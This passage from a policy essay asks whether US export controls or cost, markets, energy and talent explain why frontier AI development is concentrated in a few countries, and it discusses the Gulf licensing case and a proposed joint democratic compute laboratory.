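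### An exclusive game, with or without export controls

Li warned in 2025 that controls would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Few countries and companies can build frontier AI, but the experience of American allies suggests that export controls are not the main reason. Japan, South Korea, France and Britain could buy Nvidia's chips without the restrictions China faced, yet none has an independent developer at the frontier. China has come closer than any of them despite facing the tightest restrictions.

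Cost explains much of this. Developing a model whose final training run takes 10^26 FLOP requires roughly $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion of rented compute, including experiments, if the final run is as small a share of the total as at the companies Denain and Wu studied. A final run the size of Grok 4's would require five times as much. Many governments could afford to do this once, but OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, about $50 billion, exceeds the yearly economic output of about half the world's countries. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in its largest funding round of 2025, about 4% of OpenAI's budget.

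A developer also has to earn back what it spends, and American companies have a large home market and investors willing to wait. Energy matters less to the total cost, but its availability determines where a company can build quickly, which makes the Gulf attractive. Experienced researchers tend to go where the chips and salaries already are. These factors would concentrate frontier AI in a few places even if BIS abolished every licence requirement.

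CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast even American companies can expand, and warns that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists. A chip that Nvidia can't sell to China could go to a buyer in Tokyo or São Paulo, but large American companies can usually pay more.

Li's charge fits the Gulf much better. The Emirates have the capital and the electricity, but since 2023 American licensing has limited how many chips they can buy and who may control them. Without those limits they might have built a third centre of frontier AI, although they would still have had to recruit most of the researchers from abroad. American officials reply that G42 once had close ties to Chinese companies, and that chips in Abu Dhabi could have ended up serving those companies.

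Countries could also pool their money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A joint European, Japanese and Korean laboratory could pay for a frontier training run and legally buy the chips. Its members would have to agree on where to build it, who would own the model weights and how to keep paying for later models.
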